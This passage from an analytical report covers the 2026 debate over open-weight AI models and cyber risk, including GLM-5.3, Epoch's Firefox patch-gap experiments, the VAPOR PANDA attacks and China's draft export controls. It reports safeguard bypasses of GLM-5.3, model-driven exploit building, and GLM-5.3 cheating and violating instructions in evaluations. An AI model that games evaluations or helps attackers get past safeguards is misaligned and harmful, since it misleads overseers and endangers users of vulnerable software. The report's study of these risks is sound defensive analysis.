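Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He argued that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files until they pay, can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. He said developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

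SaferAI had tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The lack of refusals worries Papadatos, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face.

Delangue is right that a good defence is easy to copy. Once a maintainer has written a patch, or a security company has written a rule that recognises an attack, a million organisations can use it at little extra cost. But exploits are just as easy to copy, and they work on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch. Papadatos's hospital may be able to download the same patch as everyone else, but before installing it, the hospital has to check that it won't break a scanner or a patient-record system, and find a time when it can switch the machine off.

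### When shared access helps defenders

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these delays. Suppose attackers would find a flaw by themselves on day *A*, and the software's maintainer publishes a fix on day *P*. Since the fix also reveals the flaw, attackers learn about it on day *A* or day *P*, whichever comes first. If they need *e* days to build an exploit and an organisation needs *i* days to install the fix, the organisation is exposed for

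exposure = (P + i) − (min(A, P) + e)

days, or not at all if the result is negative.

If the maintainer publishes the fix before attackers find the flaw, the formula reduces to *i* − *e*. For example, a cloud company might install fixes in one day and a hospital in 60. If building an exploit takes two weeks, the company is safe and the hospital is exposed for 46 days. If a new model cuts that time to two days, the company is still safe, but the hospital is exposed for 58 days. If attackers instead find the flaw 30 days before the fix is published, the company is exposed for 29 days and the hospital for 88. These illustrative numbers show that finding flaws first fully protects only organisations that patch quickly.

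An open-weight model that is good at hacking helps both maintainers and attackers find flaws sooner, and it also helps attackers build exploits faster. It does very little to speed up installing fixes. So defenders gain most from shared access when the people who find a flaw also control the machines that run the software. Hugging Face was nearly in this position, because it could fix its own processing software on its own servers at once. It also had the staff and hardware to run GLM-5.2. Most hospitals have neither, so its experience is weak evidence of how they would fare.

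Some organisations cannot patch their equipment because its maker has gone out of business or stopped issuing fixes. They can isolate the equipment or monitor it more closely, but a model that finds another flaw in it mostly helps the attacker. The executive order of 2 June included help for small organisations, but that help addressed only part of this problem.

Whether maintainers or attackers find flaws first depends partly on how AI developers release their models. Maintainers with access to the best closed models could use the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had measured to look for flaws before attackers get similar capabilities. A volunteer maintainer of an open-source library who lacks such access gets the capability on the same day as attackers. Even then, maintainers have the advantage of knowing their code and can check new versions before anyone else sees them, but they still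 have to fix the flaws they find.

The letter's argument that open weights help defenders is strongest for models around GLM-5.2's level, which many defenders can use and which still struggle with long attacks. It is weakest when a model is much better than its predecessors at building exploits and its developer publishes the weights before maintainers have had time to use it. Giving maintainers early access before an open release would keep many of the benefits the signatories want, but organizations that patch slowly would still be exposed.

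### Who profits from each answer

Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so it benefits when companies can run their own. Microsoft and Palantir want to control their customers' AI costs, and their chief executives had argued that open models would help, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. The security companies that signed know more about defence than most, but they also want cheap models to build into their products.

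A ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from cheaper competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", and that Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter made it the obvious target. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but argued against one, which is some evidence against the accusation.

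His other proposals would still help Anthropic. Stopping distillation would make it harder for rivals to copy Claude, and a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one. The exemption for less capable models partly addresses this second problem, but Mishcon de Reya warns that AI labs should not set its threshold alone.

These interests are a good reason to distrust either side's claims about how dangerous or useful a model is, but they are not evidence of how long a hospital takes to install a patch or whether attackers find a flaw before its maintainer does.

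The signatories largely got what they wanted in the short term. After the outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration shifted its focus to making American models more competitive, according to the New York Times report. Limits on the use of Chinese models were still under negotiation in early August. Signatories could still object to particular open releases. On 17 August, three weeks after OpenAI signed the letter, its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by publicly warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

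## GLM-5.3 and the search for real-world harm

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. For that reason, the company said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights, which it did later that month. People had been arguing since April about what would happen if anyone could download a model like Claude Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 was the first downloadable model close enough to it to provide some evidence.

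### What Z.ai did before publishing the weights

During the delay, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's products. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, the company had added one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Most of these measures protect only Z.ai's own service. Critics cited by the journalists Baptista and Chen pointed out that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter a model. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests.

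Z.ai's warnings to software maintainers were probably more useful, because a fixed flaw stays fixed no matter who has the weights. The company had worked with Chinese security teams to search open-source projects for flaws. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, experts reviewed the results, removed duplicates and confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, with 1,097 of the vulnerabilities rated medium to high severity. Z.ai set up a public ledger to track them and began notifying the affected projects.

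Only 53 of the findings, about 2 per cent, were public when Z.ai announced the model. A low figure is expected, since researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maintainer has fixed it. It doesn't show how many of the flaws remained unfixed when the weights came out, but two weeks gave volunteer maintainers very little time to fix theirs.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The researcher took this as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Cyber risk had now changed how an open-weight model was released, which had not happened with gpt-oss. The change was small, because Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with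 vetted partners, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on tasks rather than raw text. In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. The word "emergent" is slightly misleading, because Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company must therefore have expected some improvement, though the size of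 it may have been a surprise.

This makes developers' pre-release tests look less reassuring. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for hacking in 2025, its scores barely moved, and they took this as evidence about the worst an attacker could do with the weights. Z.ai raised GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, by its own count, through training that left the base model unchanged. People had been able to download GLM-5.2 since June. Few of them could have afforded or organised the same training, but a state might have, and it would not have needed Z.ai to release GLM-5.3.

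### Had GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

Nathan Lambert, who had called the alarm over open weights in April misguided, wrote in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that GLM-5.3 crossed Mythos Preview's threshold "by all measures". He quoted this a few weeks later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

The best support for his claim is the near tie between the two models in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs. In Anthropic's internal test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took control of the program in 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, according to Kumari. Even a success rate this low can be useful to an attacker who can easily retry.

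Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. The model worked for eight hours, a person spent 20 minutes on it, and the total cost was $20.40. These results come from skilled people who knew what to ask for, so they are better evidence of what a professional could do with GLM-5.3 than of what a beginner could.

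Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully matched closed models. Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's index, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was also much less reliable than leading closed models on long, multi-stage attacks, and some of its successes may not have been genuine. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security firm Irregular had seen the model violate its instructions in some evaluations, though it succeeded at some multi-stage attacks in others.

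Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic gave to trusted partners in June. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 led by 78.0 per cent to 54.4. In a test with a six-hour time limit, Mythos 5 completed 247 exploit tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Nobody had independently verified these figures when CNA reported them.

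GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for flaws that somebody has already pointed out, but probably not at carrying out an attack from start to finish, so "by all measures" is too strong. If GLM-5.3 is the less dangerous model, a quiet month after its release is weaker evidence for Lambert's inference that Mythos Preview would have been harmless.

### Lambert's first verdict

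In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Lambert wrote that people had been able to download GLM-5.3's weights for over a month and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected more cybersecurity incidents and a worse-off society in that case, but he called this an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a step change in risk.

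He also argued that his opponents had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that the open-weight models of 2026 would cripple digital infrastructure and cause harm of a kind AI had never caused before. He thought, on the evidence he had, that they were "set up to be wrong".

Putting the disagreement in this form is useful because both sides had often argued about open weights without saying what would change their minds. But a month was too short for the test. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of the GTG-1002 campaign, although it could see everything the attackers asked its model to do. When attackers run a model privately, victims have to work out from traces on their own machines whether AI was used at all. The lack of public evidence in early October mostly shows that nothing enormous and obvious had happened in September.

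### The patch gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, directly tested what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes its experiments on the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines.

The gap exists because open-source developers work in public. Someone who fixes a flaw in Firefox adds the corrected code to a repository that anyone can read, but users get it only with the next release. An attacker who studies the change can work out the flaw in the old version, which users are still running. This used to require a lot of expertise and time, or special access to one of the best closed models. Epoch asked whether an open-weight model could now do it alone.

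The team tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each version of Firefox, they gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when that version came out and allowed it up to 48 hours to produce an attack. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

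That price leaves out most of the work. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An unsophisticated hacker wouldn't have had the money or skill for this, but once somebody has built such a setup, others can copy it.

Reading the fixes was also not enough. Firefox has several layers of protection, and all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, and the team expects the fix to make similar attacks harder. The experiment also slightly supports the defenders' case for open weights, because researchers outside the big laboratories used a downloadable model to help make a browser safer.

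The team also spent about $100,000 on using GLM-5.3 against Chrome, but the model failed. It had done well on ExploitBench, which uses part of Chrome, but that benchmark removes one of the browser's main defences. Ament and colleagues don't find the failure very comforting, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for them, including Z.ai, blocked any of the work. The team had described the work as a security exercise, but says its actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

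### How long users are exposed

The patch gap only matters if attackers can build an exploit before the fix reaches users. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on already-public flaws, the median Firefox fix had waited 19 days for release. An attacker who needed two days to build an exploit would have had 17 days to use it before the release. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates, so a fix that goes into the next update waits about a week at most. The same attacker would then have at most about five days, plus however long people put off restarting their browser.

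Anthropic points out that Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically. Companies typically take many weeks or months to fix flaws in the software they run. For them, it makes little difference whether an attacker needs two days or ten, and faster releases don't help until they install them.

Epoch recommends keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, getting them to users faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, which depend on outsiders reading proposed changes. Closed-source software has some protection because attackers see only the compiled program, but Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work back from a Windows update to the flaw it fixes. Epoch had not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

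Even with a reliable exploit for Firefox, an attacker is several steps from causing harm. The attacker has to get people to visit the page while they still have the old version. The stolen files or login cookies have to be worth something, and the attacker has to use them before the victim or a bank notices. Lambert cites the study as an example of how many things have to go right for an attacker. Epoch measured the step that used to need the most expertise and did not attack anyone. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

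### An attack on more than 200 organisations

The strongest evidence that a model with published weights had contributed to real attacks came from the security company CrowdStrike on 29 October. It reported that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA, which it links to China, had used a DeepSeek model against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 American organisations in sectors such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power. CrowdStrike observed the activity over 11 days, starting on 17 October, and traced it to a single controller.

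The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of what it has discovered and a planner that divides a break-in into tasks for several agents. The GTG-1002 operators had to build this sort of scaffold themselves in 2025, but ARTEX was free to download. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but that copies kept circulating, along with a commercial edition. A developer who tries to recall published model weights can expect the same result.

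A person still directed the agents, giving them instructions in Chinese. The main change was in speed and breadth. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that a human hacker typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The agents also pursued several routes into a network at once and switched when one failed. CrowdStrike concluded that this probably lets one operator try more techniques on more targets than they could manually, according to passages quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026).

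The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets, but that figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence of a break-in. It confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine organisations, where the attackers installed a backdoor, tried passwords on many accounts and explored the network. Outsiders have more reason to trust CrowdStrike's account than Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, because CrowdStrike published technical indicators that other defenders can check against their own systems and Anthropic had not.

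Others besides VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX. Microsoft linked it to the compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup by another China-aligned group, Storm-0940. In several cases, the group gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after choosing a target. CrowdStrike also found ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions and thought one person in China was probably behind the attacks. Google's threat researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August. They said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

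### What the attacks owe to open weights

AI clearly made these attacks faster, but it is much less certain that open weights did, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models as an online service. The published accounts don't establish whether VAPOR PANDA ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for the service. iTnews reports that the group also used "a second commercial model", which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. This suggests that at least some of the work went through a company's servers. If DeepSeek hosted the model, the case would be about a provider's poor monitoring, because DeepSeek could have noticed the activity and cut the group off, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Nobody could have done that if the group ran the weights itself.

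ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker who lost access to DeepSeek could therefore have tried a closed model, but would have had to get past the safeguards and might have lost their accounts partway through.

DeepSeek's price may have mattered more than its ability. CrowdStrike said ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single break-in. At the average price AISI paid in its July tests, that many tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike's figure covers only the text the planners read, and the group may have used another version of DeepSeek. But a difference of that size would matter to anyone attacking 200 organisations at once. Published weights help keep the price low because any hosting company can offer the model.

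DeepSeek's V4-Pro was also well behind the leading closed models on AISI's cyber range. If VAPOR PANDA used it or something similar, the October attacks didn't require a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and a rule against publishing models that capable would not have prevented them. The attacks are also poor evidence about GLM-5.3. None of the three companies named it as the attackers' model in these accounts, although the model CrowdStrike didn't identify could have been GLM-5.3.

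Before GLM-5.3 came out, Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* predicted something very like this. He expected attackers to manage teams of hacking agents with privately run open-weight models, and thought that models at GLM-5.2's level were already good enough. He was right about how attackers would work and probably right about how capable the models needed to be. But it hasn't been shown that the attackers ran their models privately, and that part of his prediction matters most for the argument over open weights.

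### "Black October"

In the second half of October, people began using the name "Black October" for a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. Lambert says the name marks the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain, and a TechCrunch report that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions.

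A critical disclosure means somebody has found a serious flaw and made it public, usually so that people can fix it. It doesn't show that anybody has used the flaw in an attack, or that an AI model found it, let alone an open-weight one. Binance may have lost a lot of money, but thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before language models could help, and Lambert himself says the industry is a poor place to look for new harm from AI.

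Much of the confusion comes from treating four counts as one.

| What people count | An example from 2026 | Why it can rise without more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | More than 10,000 through Project Glasswing (Fasano and colleagues) | Defenders search harder or have better models |
| Flaws disclosed | 53 of the 2,436 found by Z.ai and its partners (My Big Plunge) | Maintainers finish their fixes, or an embargo ends |
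| Attacks attempted | More than 200 organisations in 11 days (The Vanguard USA) | Automation makes failed attempts cheap |
| Damage done | Activity after a break-in at nine organisations (The Vanguard USA) | Investigators confirm older break-ins |

Defenders had spent the spring and summer finding enormous numbers of flaws and keeping most of them secret until fixes were ready. A wave of disclosures in the autumn is what one would expect if that work was going well. Lambert similarly reads the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. But disclosures can also do harm, because Epoch's experiments show that attackers can use a published fix to learn where to look. A month with many fixes therefore also has many patch gaps.

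Counts of attacks are also hard to interpret. CrowdStrike recorded roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase is presumably real, given how quickly ARTEX spread, but some may reflect better detection, because analysts who have learned to recognise ARTEX will find it where they would have missed it before.

Even the lowest figure in the table doesn't really measure damage. An attacker who has explored a foreign ministry's network may have stolen years of diplomatic messages or nothing of value. Spies rarely announce what they took, so the harm from this kind of attack may stay unknown for years, whereas a ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital is much easier to see. Public evidence is therefore more likely to reveal the disasters people feared in April than the quieter losses that VAPOR PANDA would be expected to cause.

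### What Lambert kept and what he took back

Lambert published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, the day after CrowdStrike's report. He wrote that he largely stood by his earlier argument but was "nervous about it", and that he was not a cyber expert. He still thought the evidence pointed to an acceleration.

He mainly regretted the word "fine". He now expected that companies would be forced to change how they build and maintain software, which would be expensive and take a lot of hard work. He thought "fine" was still a fair description for people who already expected AI to bring serious difficulties, but that it understated the problem for anyone who didn't. He also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had discussed the danger in measured terms. He distinguished between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure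 going down, but admitted that the distinction was subtle.

Lambert also checked whether his opponents had really predicted a disaster, and gave three examples from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, it would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz had written that attackers would have unknown exploits for essentially all software and that the result would be chaos. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's prediction was more reasonable, and noted that the chaos had so far affected only people running large digital products.

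These quotations make weaker claims than the prediction Lambert set out to refute, since none of them is a prediction of crippled infrastructure within a month or two of an open release. Only Wiblin's is an unqualified claim of disaster. Anthropic wrote "could" and gave no date, which makes its statement almost impossible to refute and therefore uninformative. Lambert replies that what people hear matters too, and that officials in Washington had come away thinking of Mythos Preview as a cyber weapon. That is a fair complaint about the tone of the debate, but it doesn't show that a forecast failed.

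Some other forecasts from that spring were more specific. Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026) expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months. Epoch has shown that such attacks are now cheaper to prepare, but neither its study nor CrowdStrike's count of attacks measures how often they happen. *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, forecast that unskilled attackers would have tools once limited to states within months, and certainly within a year. A capable model did become available on that schedule, but the best-documented user in October was a group that CrowdStrike had been tracking since 2021. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* bet that the danger was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed. So far that looks right about the damage,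 but somewhat less so about how quickly attackers adopted AI.

The evidence of real-world harm had changed little by the end of the autumn. In mid-November, Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese developers had begun to weaken the hacking abilities of their new models, but the attack they cited was still CrowdStrike's DeepSeek case. On the public evidence up to December 2026, "acceleration" describes the autumn better than "disaster", and nobody has shown that GLM-5.3's release caused a major attack.

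This is weaker evidence for Lambert's boldest claim, that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been fine. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If attackers had received Mythos on the same day as defenders, they could have chosen from all of those flaws. The fairly quiet weeks after August may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that holding Mythos back worked, and these explanations support opposite conclusions about the next release.

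## Weakened releases and draft rules in autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including software that writes malicious code and the weights of the country's largest models. Over the next month, Moonshot and Tencent announced models that they had deliberately made worse at hacking, and Alibaba launched a flagship model without releasing its weights. In Washington, a House investigation and a proposed disclosure rule also targeted Chinese open-weight models, though mostly for other reasons.

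### What the draft would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The ministries proposed adding 40 entries, including five on biomedicine and 12 on solar power, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26.

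Two of the AI entries are about hacking. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that generate malicious code, adapt it to get past defences and automatically alter it to avoid detection. The ban would apply only to tools that meet certain technical thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools for finding vulnerabilities would need only a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, links this lighter treatment to the tools' usefulness for defence as well as attack.

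The most important entry for open weights covers the core technology of large models, which includes their weights, source code and architecture. A company would need a licence to export this technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- *Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.* The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), citing estimates from Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
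- *It has at least 2 trillion parameters.* Only four Chinese models since mid-2024 did, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none.
- *It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.* The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, among other things, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

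None of these conditions is a good measure of how dangerous a model is in an attacker's hands. GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, falls below both numerical thresholds. So do DeepSeek's models, one of which VAPOR PANDA used in its October attacks. The top-ten condition might cover GLM-5.3, but it might also cover a harmless model that is popular or ranks among the world's ten safest. A company could also design a model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters.

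The draft would also require a licence for models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models where such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data used and the developer meets several other conditions. This requirement protects Chinese secrets and has little to do with what a foreign user might do with the model.

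The AI entries in China's draft do not include help with biological weapons. Elsewhere, the draft bans exports of techniques for modifying pathogens to give them new functions. The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exceptions for ordinary drug development don't apply to this ban. But the ban covers laboratory techniques, not a model that could explain them to a novice. China had therefore written an AI rule that, much like the United States' June executive order, names cyber offense but not biology.

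### Why most open releases would get through

The draft is much more lenient towards publishing a model than towards selling it privately. A Chinese developer would need an ordinary export licence to give the weights of a 3-trillion-parameter model to one foreign bank. To publish the same weights worldwide, it could use an "automatic" licence, which would let it go ahead almost as soon as it had filed the paperwork, according to the ministry statement in etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026). The controls would not apply to AI technology already in the public domain.

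This is nearly backwards as a way to prevent cyberattacks, because the bank is easy to identify and unlikely to hack anyone, whereas a published model is available to any extortion gang with enough hardware. According to Akin, the public-domain exemption covers even the AI technologies whose export the draft would otherwise ban. ARTEX, the hacking framework used in the October attacks, was free to download until its developer withdrew it, so the ban might not have applied to it even if it met the technical thresholds.

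Foreign customers could also keep using a restricted model through an app or an API. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. This part of the draft makes more sense as a precaution against misuse, because a company that runs the model itself can watch for attacks and close accounts.

A licence requirement for open weights can do much good only before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Beijing would have such a chokepoint, since even an automatic licence requires a filing. The ministry has promised to let releases through for now, but *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, in The Indian Express, points out that it could later narrow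 or withdraw automatic licensing. That power would matter a great deal if a Chinese laboratory built an open-weight model far better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but the draft does not commit the ministry to block its release.

The draft rule's leniency towards technology already in the public domain may speed up some releases. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the rule becomes final. Developers who rush would presumably spend less time testing for cyber risk and warning software maintainers.

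### What took effect

The announcement included an interim registration system that did not have to wait for the consultation. From 16 October, companies had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and exports already under way also had to be registered. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

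By 22 October, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models, according to a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that the account also assured AI companies they could carry on business as usual. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

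Companies that register tell the ministry what they are exporting, to whom and for what purpose. This can help Beijing track where its technology goes, but it reveals little about whether a model can build exploits. VAPOR PANDA was using a DeepSeek model in its attacks the same week the state-affiliated account announced DeepSeek's registration. A company could therefore complete the new procedure without anyone having established how much its models helped attackers. CrowdStrike hadn't yet published its findings, so the timing doesn't show that the ministry ignored a known danger.

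The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 17 November, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a proposal and warned companies not to rely on the promised exemptions until the final rules appeared. In an article dated 20 November, Akin wrote that the list of technologies and the range of activities that companies must register were unsettled. Registration was therefore the only binding requirement, and the restrictions on model weights were still only proposed.

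### Preventing attacks or gaining leverage

The ministry gave cyberattacks as its main example of why AI needed controls. Its spokesperson said malicious-code tools could be used to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could endanger national security and humanity's common security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" got hold of them. This argument, which doesn't rely on the risk of a pandemic, is close to the one American critics make against open-weight models.

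Concern about cyberattacks explains only a small part of the list, however. The draft also covers the design of advanced AI chips, software for linking more than 10,000 of them, gene-therapy platforms and solar-cell production. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors as saying that China has a growing advantage in all three industries. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia saw the move as a response to Western rules on technological sovereignty.

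The rule on foreign control probably has a commercial origin too. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review later led to the deal being reversed. Under the new catalogue, Beijing could require an export licence for a similar sale even if the company had moved abroad, which would keep a valuable company Chinese but would not prevent hacking.

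ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models seem mainly to protect intellectual property, while those on cyber capabilities protect the state. It warns against separating the two motives too sharply, because Xi Jinping has called intellectual property protection a matter of national security.

Officials had been working on the draft since the first half of the year, according to the state-affiliated account, so it was not a reaction to the events of the autumn. By late July, the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Reuters reporting recounted by the think tank CNAS (2026). The options included barring public release. These discussions came after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but before GLM-5.3 and CrowdStrike's report.

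Beijing also has strong reasons to keep open releases going. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that open releases help make up for China's shortage of computing power. In August they thought Beijing was moving towards a tiered system, in which developers could freely release basic models, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. The October draft looks like a cautious step in that direction, but it mostly leaves out the review. As Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observers had been predicting a crackdown on open weights since January 2025, but the releases continued.

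Cyber risk is a believable reason for the ban on malicious-code tools and the licence on vulnerability discovery, but a much less convincing one for the thresholds for large models. The ministry made publishing weights easier than selling them privately, which it is unlikely to have done if it mainly feared how attackers would use them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, is probably right that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply but did not yet intend to.

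### Moonshot weakens Kimi K3.1 Pro

About a week after the ministries published the draft, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with around 3 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

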